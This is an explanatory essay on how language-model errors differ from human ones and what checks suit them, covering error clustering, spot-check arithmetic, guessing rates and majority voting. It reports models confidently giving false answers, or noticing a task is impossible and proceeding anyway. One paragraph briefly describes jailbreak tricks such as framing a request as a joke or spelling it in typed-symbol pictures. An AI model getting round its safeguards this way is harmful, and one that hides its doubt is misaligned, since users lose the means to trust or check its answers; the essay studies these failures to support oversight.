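# Error checking designed for language models: catching mistakes that do not follow human patterns

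## How existing checks are fitted to human mistakes

Newspapers employ copyeditors, banks ask for a second signature on large payments, factories inspect a few items from each batch, and appeal courts review the decisions of lower ones. These checks were developed for people's work, and they succeed partly because people make mistakes in fairly regular ways. Organisations now give a growing share of their writing, coding and clerical judgment to language models, and the old checks may not suit the mistakes these programs make. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that language models make different mistakes than people do and need correction systems designed for them.

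### What a language model is, and why its answers vary

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right token more probable. When someone asks the trained model a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

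Nothing in that loop tests whether a statement is true. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) describes two consequences. Where the training text is thin, a probable continuation can be fluent but false, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. An early mistake can also compound, because the model builds each answer on its own earlier output.

The picking step usually involves chance. A token with a probability of 0.7 comes up about seven times in ten. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and each answer is one *sample* from the model.

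Operators can remove this source of chance by setting a parameter, the temperature, to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. The answers still vary. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the main cause to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this effect in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 identical runs produced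 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page that reuses Thinking Machines' title.

### Error profiles

An *error profile* is how a person's or system's mistakes are distributed over topics, difficulty, repeated attempts and time, together with any signs that accompany them. Two bookkeepers can each get 1% of entries wrong and still have different profiles. If one makes mistakes only on foreign-currency invoices, a supervisor can catch them all by checking just those invoices, whereas catching all of the other's mistakes would mean checking every entry if they could be anywhere.

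The foreign-currency mistakes are *clustered errors*, meaning that they occur together, so finding one is a reason to expect others nearby. *Correlated errors* occur when two or more checkers go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance. Suppose that two people must sign off each payment, and each overlooks one bad payment in ten. If their oversights are independent, one bad payment in a hundred gets past both. If they overlook exactly the same payments, perhaps because both trust the same supplier, one in ten gets past, and the second signature adds nothing. People and machines can share blind spots too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, warns that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the shortcuts in thinking that mislead doctors.

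*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. About 80% of the statements a well-calibrated forecaster makes with 80% confidence turn out true. Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. A novice who is right half the time and claims only 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and quite easy to supervise.

### What familiar checks assume about people

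Some checks are designed for people who get tired. The *Dealer Responsibilities* rule in the Florida Administrative Code requires card rooms to move each dealer to a different table at least every three hours. Schneier and Sanders say casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Rotation presumably also makes it harder for a dealer to collude with a player.

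*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the belief behind such rules to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Laboratory studies followed, with a recommendation of half-hour shifts, and regulators later limited airport baggage screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous viewing. Newer experiments can reproduce the decline. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who monitored a display for rare targets missed 40% of them in the first block of trials and up to 76% by the last, though these figures are rough because each block had only two targets. When targets were frequent, performance improved with time.

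Yet the decline doesn't always appear in real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the breast screening of 1,069,566 women, whose mammograms 360 experts read at their own pace. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became rarer, with the share of women recalled for further tests dropping from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the end. The researchers conclude that screening services should let experts choose how long their sessions last. So a check can be badly fitted even to human mistakes if its designers relied on error patterns found in the laboratory and never measured them on the job.

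Spot checks rely on a different assumption, that errors cluster. An editor who finds a wrong date reads the rest of that page more slowly, which makes sense if the writer was distracted or didn't know the subject well. Some direct evidence suggests that lapses come in runs. In *Single‐Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring*, 59% of the errors participants made while their minds wandered came in runs of two or more, compared with 38% of those they made while on task. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.042), but its direction fits everyday experience.

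Referral to a specialist relies on people recognizing the limits of their knowledge, since a general practitioner refers a patient when unsure. The evidence that people can do this is mixed. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists' average confidence fell from 75.7 on an easy virtual patient to 61.9 on a medium one, but was about the same, at 62.6, on the hardest.

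In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in medical residents' average confidence accounted for only about 3% of the differences in their accuracy. The residents wanted to consult a reference in 59% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68% of those they got wrong, a gap that could be due to chance. They did find the cases they got wrong more complex, and worked harder on them. People's self-doubt therefore seems to be a real but imprecise sign of error, which matters when comparing them with machines.

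Some old checks don't depend on why a mistake happened. A surgical team counts every instrument before closing the patient, and the count reveals a missing clamp whether the surgeon was tired, confused or unlucky.

### Schneier and Sanders's argument

Schneier and Sanders describe four features of human mistakes. Mistakes tend to come at the edges of a person's knowledge. They cluster, so one mistake in calculus suggests more mistakes in calculus. They become more or less frequent with conditions such as fatigue and distraction. They also often accompany ignorance, so someone who gets some calculus questions wrong is likely to answer "I don't know" to others. Schneier and Sanders write that, to the extent that AI systems make mistakes in the same way, society can apply all its existing correction systems to them.

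They claim that language models mostly do not. In their account, model errors come at "seemingly random times" and are spread more evenly across the range of knowledge, so a model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models word false answers just as confidently as true ones. This matters most in work with many steps. A business that asks a model for advice has to check both that the model handles the factors behind a product's profitability and that it "won't forget what money is".

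These claims undermine different checks. If errors are spread evenly over topics, finding one mistake in a spot check no longer helps the inspector find others, and giving only the hard cases a second look becomes less effective. If confidence stays high when the answer is wrong, nothing triggers a referral. Rotation has no purpose because a model does not tire. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* draws the same contrast in medicine. It cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with self-reported major errors, while a model's accuracy can change when someone reorders the same clinical information.

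The essay proposes two directions for research, one of which is to build models whose mistakes are more like human ones. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than intelligible ones. The essay does not discuss one drawback, which is that a reviewer may be more likely to make a humanlike mistake too, and so to miss it, even though such mistakes are easier to anticipate. Making models err like people could therefore replace unusual errors with ones that are correlated with reviewers' own.

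The other approach is to build correction systems for the errors that models actually make. The authors say that asking a model to double-check its own work helps somewhat, but it can also produce a plausible but false justification. They consider it more novel to ask the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which works because machines don't get impatient with repetition.

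They also concede that models' mistakes resemble human ones in many ways. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, as pollsters also find with people. Models tend to favor words that were common in their training text, answering "America" when the question is about a less familiar place, much as people seize on whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. The tricks that get a model to break its developer's rules often look like social engineering, such as claiming that a request is only a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group got dangerous answers by spelling out the question in pictures made of typed symbols. The essay ends by advising people to confine AI decision-making to uses that suit its actual abilities.

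*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that AI mistakes don't call for new methods, because ordinary safety engineering already keeps severe risks from mistakes low in industry and should do so for AI as long as people keep applying it. The paper also says that more capable systems will make fewer mistakes, and that the main exceptions are settings such as the military, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks. This position is reasonable for catastrophic harm, which is the paper's subject, but it does less to answer Schneier and Sanders on everyday work, because greater capability reduces the number of errors without determining where the remaining ones occur.

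### What a spot check loses when errors scatter

How much the location of errors matters can be calculated using acceptance sampling, a method industry developed long ago. An inspector examines a few randomly chosen items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

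Suppose 1,000 items of office work come in 20 batches of 50, with 10 errors among them. An inspector samples 5 items from each batch and rechecks the entire batch if any of the 5 is wrong. Assume the inspector recognises every error on sight and corrects it.

Suppose first that all 10 errors lie in one batch. The inspector misses them only if all 5 sampled items come from the 40 good ones:

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31

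The check therefore has a probability of about 0.69 of catching the bad batch and removing all 10 errors. It removes about 7 errors on average, but nearly a third of the time it removes none.

If the 10 errors are instead scattered at random over the 1,000 items, any given error remains if the inspector does not sample it (probability 0.9) and the 5 items sampled from its batch include none of the other nine errors (about 0.956). The product is 0.86, so the inspector has a 14% chance of removing each error and removes about 1.4 of the 10 on average.

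The error rate is 1% in both cases, and the workload is similar. The inspector reads about 131 items on average when the errors share a batch and about 144 when they are scattered. But 144 items picked at random from the whole pile would also contain about 1.4 errors. When errors are scattered, rechecking a suspicious batch therefore finds no more of them than random checking would, and an inspector would have to read roughly 700 items to remove 7 errors.

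The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* reaches the same conclusion about the same plan, which samples 5 items from a batch of 50 and rejects the batch if any of them is defective. In its example, 4% of items are defective and the defects are distributed by chance. The plan rejects 18.5% of the batches, yet the batches it accepts are still 3.6% defective. The unsampled items in the rejected batches are hardly worse than those in the accepted ones, so a defect in the sample gives almost no information about the rest of the batch.

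The standard formula for what remains after such a check has this assumption built in. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the long-run defect rate, when inspectors fully recheck and repair rejected batches, as

AOQ = *p*ₐ × *p* × (*N* − *n*) / *N*

where AOQ stands for average outgoing quality, *p* is the defect rate of incoming work, *p*ₐ the probability that a batch passes, *N* the batch size and *n* the sample size. With *p* = 0.01, *N* = 50 and *n* = 5, a batch passes with a probability of about 0.951 and the outgoing rate is 0.86%, which leaves 8.6 of the 10 errors in place. The formula holds when every batch arrives with the same defect rate, in other words when there are no bad batches to find.

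The idea that language models scatter their errors this way is an assumption that still needs testing. Schneier and Sanders support it with examples but no count, and they hedge it with "seemingly" and "tend to". An article from United Nations University repeats the claim without the hedges, saying that AI mistakes appear "randomly across all subjects". Some measurements suggest otherwise. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that model errors in mathematics were more tightly grouped by type than human ones, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors on puzzle tasks fell into categories in much the same proportions as people's. Errors of one type can still be spread over all 20 batches. The inspector's rule would then fail as badly as before, but someone who knew the type could search the whole pile for it.

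## Do language-model errors really fall without a pattern?

Schneier and Sanders make four separate claims about language-model errors: they are scattered across topics, they have little to do with what people find hard, they differ in kind from human errors, and they come with no sign of doubt. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and which ones are true affects how easily the errors can be caught. For example, a teacher marking a model's homework can cope with bizarre mistakes if they are all in one chapter, or with mistakes in every chapter if the model leaves blank the questions it can't answer.

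### Early studies

Some of the best early evidence came from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project). The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and did small office jobs such as reformatting an agenda. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it, and put each question to the models in 15 wordings.

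The models got fewer answers right as questions became harder for people, but errors never disappeared, even on the easiest questions. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers, starts to treat it as a calculator, and then watches it fail at "Add 3913 and 92". No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one exception to this weakness on easy questions was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A supervisor who double-checked only the hard questions would therefore have found a disproportionate share of these models' errors, but could not have trusted the answers to the easier ones.

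Nobody can test a model on everything, so people try a few questions and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples over 79 tasks. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, then used its predictions in place of people's to score eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect of them.

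GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, for a user who hands over a question whenever success looks more likely than not. For a cautious user who demands 99% confidence, it had the worst, 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model. That second gap is small and rests on simulated beliefs. In one example of the failures behind it, Llama-2 70B, one of Meta's models, worked out an economic ratio correctly and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right, since a person who can do economics can usually do sums.

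Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model can do worse in use than a weaker one, even if it is right wherever the weaker one is right and on some other questions too. This can happen when its extra successes lead people to give it questions it can't answer. Their example is a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will make more mistakes with it than with a model that can obviously only add.

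All of these models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering. Their results establish that the problem existed in 2023, but measuring how much of it remains requires later work.

### Do models and people find the same things hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared the two kinds of difficulty directly. They took questions from four exams that came with difficulty ratings from real test-takers, and had 21 models answer them, from the 2023 model Llama 2 up to GPT-5. They then treated the models as if they were a class of students and fitted the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

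P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the ability of the model that answers and β is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is one half. The researchers fitted the formula to all the answers to estimate each question's difficulty for models, then compared it with the question's difficulty for students. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that both groups rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

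| Exam | Correlation of student and model difficulty | All questions: share that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
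| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, the questions hardest for students were almost as easy for the models as the rest. On the other three exams, questions that were harder for students were also harder for the models. Nearly all the models could solve 54.6% of the SAT mathematics questions overall, but only 32.2% of the hard ones. The last column shows that hardly any question that students found easy defeated most of the models. This is evidence against the idea that a model is as likely to fail on a trivial question as on an advanced one, although any single model could still have missed an easy question.

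The correlations probably understate the relationship somewhat, because there were many questions that every model answered correctly, and these can't be ranked against each other. The remaining failures must come disproportionately from the weakest models in the group, which nobody would use for serious work today.

Still, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* found a similar figure with completely different material. It compared people's success rates on 400 visual puzzles with those of two open models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. The correlation between people and each of these four configurations was 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlation between any two configurations was 0.49 to 0.82. Models thus seem to find largely the same problems difficult, and their order of difficulty only loosely resembles the human one.

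Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no relationship between how hard exam questions were for people to grade and how hard they were for models. Hardy pooled 890 results from studies in which models marked schoolchildren's short written answers to the same ten questions, and measured how closely each model's marks agreed with those of human graders. If models struggled where people do, they should have agreed less with human graders on the questions where those graders disagreed with one another. The estimated effect of human disagreement was 0.00, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for models.

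This evidence is weaker than 890 results suggest, because there were only ten questions and the interval around the estimate runs from −0.27 to 0.28, which leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction. Hardy points out that human graders also disagree for reasons other than difficulty, such as vague marking instructions. The practical advice still seems right: an exam board shouldn't assume that a question its staff mark consistently is safe to give to a model.

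### Questions nobody would put in an exam

Exams may understate how often language models make absurd mistakes. Examiners write questions to separate good students from bad ones, so they never include questions like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question in its title. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance was short, overlooking that the car has to be there. The researchers built 1,145 questions of this kind. Each describes a task that can't work and includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The tasks include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies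 the problem and declines to produce a plan.

Of the 12 models the researchers tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30%. These rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them, and kept only those. They also didn't give the questions to people, so the results can't show how much models and people differ. Most people would probably notice the spoon, but people also miss catches when a question is full of numbers.

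The study does show that even these failures follow rules. The more irrelevant numbers a question contained, the more often models failed it, and this held within each of the four types of trap. The weaker models also failed on largely the same questions. The question's framing mattered a great deal. The researchers took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem and proceeded anyway, asked about the physical fact without the surrounding task, and got a correct answer more than 90% of the time.

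Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because they put the bare question only to models that had already identified the problem. A second test is more convincing. Instructing two models to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised their pass rates over the whole set, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge were missing.

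### Where errors collect

The car-wash failures cluster by the form of the question and have little to do with its subject. A reviewer checking office work for such failures would look for practical requests, from any department, that include many figures and leave a requirement unstated.

Other errors do cluster by subject. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that the models got nearly everything right, and that their errors were concentrated in topics where the science is still changing and in questions that required revising a probability in light of new evidence, such as the chance that someone carries a gene after a negative test. With so few errors, this pattern rests on small numbers, but a supervising geneticist would find it quite usable.

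In Hardy's pooled results, too, models agreed less with human graders on reading questions than on science questions. To mark an answer about a story, a grader has to judge whether the child understood it, whereas a science answer can more often be marked by checking for the right terms. Hardy cautions readers to trust the direction of such effects but not their size. Agreement was lower on reading questions in all seven versions of the statistical analysis.

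If models have their own scale of difficulty, a program should be able to learn it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics in *RIDE*. They had 35 models answer 2,000 difficult problems and used the Rasch formula to estimate how hard each problem was for models. They then trained a small network to predict from the text of two problems which would be harder, and used its predictions as a reward to train another model to rewrite contest problems into harder versions. The rewriting cut accuracy by 21.73% on average across 26 models. The rewritten problems may well be harder for people too, so the result doesn't isolate a weakness peculiar to machines. But if errors fell at random, a program that had learned only which problems models tend to fail could not have made them more frequent.

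Different models struggle with different traps. Wu and colleagues describe missing prerequisites, like the slotted spoon, as the hardest kind and mismatched rules, like the photographed banknotes, as the easiest. Claude Opus 4.7 fits that description, passing 30.3% of the missing-prerequisite questions and 63.1% of the mismatched-rule questions. GPT-5.5 did better on missing prerequisites, its best category at 52.8%, than on mismatched rules, where it passed 46.4%. An organisation that maps where one model goes wrong may have to start again when it switches to another.

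### Are the mistakes themselves strange?

Two people can fail on different questions and still make the same sort of mistake. The puzzle study by LeGris and colleagues is the most careful attempt so far to find out whether this is also true of a person and a model.

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver fills in a whole grid cell by cell, an answer can be wrong in many ways. The researchers started with short computer programs that carry out the correct rules. People had already written such programs for half of the puzzles, and a model generated most of the others. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model propose changes to a few lines of the puzzle's program.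 They ran every altered version and kept only those that produced exactly the same wrong grid. Each of these programs is a candidate explanation of the mistake, because the solver behaved as if it were following that slightly different rule.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead. The least common shape happens to be on the right in the first two examples, and only the third example rules out that reading.

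The method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors, after the researchers excluded those that looked like slips of the hand. For the models, the share ranged from 51.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate configuration, to 62.8% for GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest effort setting. About half of both human and model mistakes were therefore near misses, a small edit away from the right rule. Picking the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape, was the most common type of error for people and every configuration. People and models also tended to replace the true rule with a simpler one, and less accurate models simplified more. The least accurate configurations also produced more errors that fitted no category, which suggests that mistakes become more orderly as models improve, at least on these puzzles.

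LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from the altered program whether a person or a model had made the mistake. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.69 overall, and 0.68 to 0.77 for the two model configurations that were less accurate than people. For the two that were more accurate than people, it was 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance. The clues were faint, such as models more often inserting a needless arithmetic step and people more often skipping a single step of drawing or colouring.

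These results are serious evidence against the view that machine mistakes are unlike human ones, though the study's design favours similarity in two ways. The researchers could compare only the errors their method had reconstructed, and any truly strange answers are probably in the half it could not reconstruct. They also restricted the comparison to the 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations had made at least one error, which excludes every puzzle that only machines got wrong. ARC tests abstract reasoning without requiring factual knowledge, so it can't reveal errors such as a false citation or a claim that a cabbage would eat a goat.

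Together with the low correlation in difficulty, this suggests that strong models make fairly familiar mistakes, but in places where people would not expect them. That's awkward for a reviewer, who would understand the error on seeing it but does not know where to look.

### Signs of doubt

A reviewer would know where to look if models indicated which answers they were unsure of, but Zhou and colleagues found that later models did this less often. Early models often failed to give any usable answer to a question they could not handle, which was unhelpful but safe. Later models, trained to be helpful, gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. Models also did not decline more often as questions got harder. In a separate study, people checked the models' outputs and frequently accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were difficult. Relying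 on their checks was safe only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

To track this tendency Zhou and colleagues used a ratio:

guessing rate = *i* / (*i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *a* the number of questions the model avoided. Correct answers don't enter into it. The ratio describes only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer.

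The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports essentially the same ratio, which it calls the hallucination rate, for AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than a blank one. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to be wrong than right.

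By late 2026 the differences between leading models were enormous. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (The last two were running at their maximum effort setting.)

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The model with a rate of 59% gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and declines 164, so 28% of its 836 answers are false, and nothing marks the false ones. The model with a rate of 4% gets 16 wrong and declines 384, so fewer than 3% of its 616 answers are false. Its user has to take many more questions elsewhere, but knows which ones they are.

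The rate can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's previous model and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Earlier in the year, the lowest rate in its standings was 17%. This suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model.

A low rate does not guarantee quality. In one set of standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines to answer almost everything. The firm's main index therefore also counts right answers and subtracts wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.

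The questions also test only whether a model can recall facts. Declining to name an obscure treaty is different from noticing that a plan makes no sense, which the trap questions test. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the impossible task without warning in 31.1% of cases, and in another 13.5% it mentioned the problem but went ahead anyway. For the Chinese model GLM-5.1, the figures were 28.6% and 44.0%, so most of its failures included a sign of doubt that anyone who read the whole answer could see.

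Li and colleagues are more pessimistic, reporting that models can barely predict their own errors, with an average AUC of 0.56 and 0.67 for GPT-5, the best of them. But the models in that experiment rated how hard each question would be for students, with the correct answer in front of them, and the researchers checked whether the ratings were higher for questions the model itself had got wrong. A model could do badly at this and still estimate its own uncertainty fairly well. Moros-Daval (2025), who also worked on the study by Zhou and colleagues, is pursuing a more direct approach in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, measuring a model's confidence and having it decline to answer when that confidence falls below a set threshold.

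### How much of the claim survives

The idea that errors scatter evenly over topics has the least support. In genetics, grading and trap questions, researchers who sorted errors by type of question found more in some types than in others. This partly restores the value of the spot check, because the inspector with 1,000 items could sort them by type before dividing them into batches, and errors that looked scattered would then tend to share a batch. But the types have to come from measurements of the particular model, because human intuition about what is hard is a poor guide to a model's errors. The correlation is between 0.13 and 0.39 on exams and puzzles, and there may be none in grading.

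The evidence supports Schneier and Sanders more strongly on silent errors, though this now depends on the product. Their description fits GPT-4 well and is still largely true of GPT-6.2 Astra on factual questions, but it is wrong about Gemini 4 Argon. For capable models on abstract puzzles, the best evidence is against their claim that the errors are strange. Practical questions with a hidden catch may still prove them right, but someone would first have to give the same questions to people.

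They also wrote that mistakes come at "seemingly random times", and this claim is better supported. *Beyond accuracy* gave twelve models the same medical assessment work three times and reports that several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. Knowing which topics are risky won't predict a failure that comes and goes when the task hasn't changed.

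## Asking the same question many times

When a model fails at the same task only some of the time, asking again may avoid the failure. The check that Schneier and Sanders considered most novel uses this by repeating a question in slightly different words and combining the answers. It would work poorly even on patient people because they would remember their earlier answers, whereas a model can start each attempt in a new conversation with no memory of them.

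### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine answers is to count them. The operator draws several samples, with the temperature above zero so that they can differ, and keeps the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the *y* that maximises the number of samples *i* with *y*ᵢ = *y*

Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Only the final answers are compared, so two samples that reach 42 by different reasoning still agree. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in an early test Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with one sample and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

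The arithmetic is easiest on a question with two options. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number *n* of samples is right with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* samples are right. For five samples and *p* = 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.84.

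| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

Voting reinforces the answer the model gives most often. On the second question that answer is wrong, so taking more samples makes the voted result more likely to be wrong.

Voting over many samples picks the most common answer, so when there are more than two options, the vote can be right even if most samples are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so with enough samples the right one wins. If 40% of the samples instead agreed on a single wrong answer, that answer would win.

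An error that appears in only some samples is a *variance error*, and one that recurs in every sample is a *bias error*. Both can produce the same test score. A model that scores 70% might have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case taking the majority answer from 15 samples would raise its score to 95%. Or it might always be right on 70 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30, so voting would not change its score.

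Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly warn engineers in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that copies of one model tend to fail together, so their failure rates should not be multiplied as if the copies were independent components. If a model has a stable blind spot, running five copies gives no extra protection against the errors it misses, just as a second signature gives none if both signers overlook the same payments.

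### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word doesn't correct errors caused by its wording, because a phrase that steers the model towards a wrong answer probably does so in most of the samples. Asking the question in several different wordings can turn that bias error into a variance error, which a vote has some chance of removing. The new versions have to keep the same meaning, or the answers will differ because the questions do.

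The order of the options is part of the wording of a multiple-choice question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models agreed with themselves partly because of where an option stood in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, according to a summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026).

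Models that reason at length before answering seem much less sensitive to how a question is presented. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three different prompts. The first contained only the question, the second cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third told the model to answer with only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts, and shuffling the answer options made no significant difference either.

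Equal scores can hide different errors, though. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 93.2% with the options in either order, but it got 32 questions right only in the original order and another 32 only in the shuffled one. Some of these answers would have changed even if the same question had been repeated without shuffling. GPT-5's results changed on only five questions. Rewording may therefore expose more errors in weaker models, although Ku compared the versions separately and did not test how much a vote across them would improve accuracy.

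### When the answers are sentences

Votes are easy to count when the answers are letters or numbers, but harder to count when they are free text, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning and then measured how spread out the answers were across the groups.

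The procedure starts with about ten samples. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The spread is the *semantic entropy*, which *HalluScan* (2026) writes as

H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the samples in group *k*. It is zero when every sample means the same thing and grows as the samples scatter.

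Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant form called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose that seven of ten samples say G12C in various phrasings, two say G12D and one names a different protein. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

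Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.35. An operator could set a threshold and have a person look up the drug whenever the score exceeds it.

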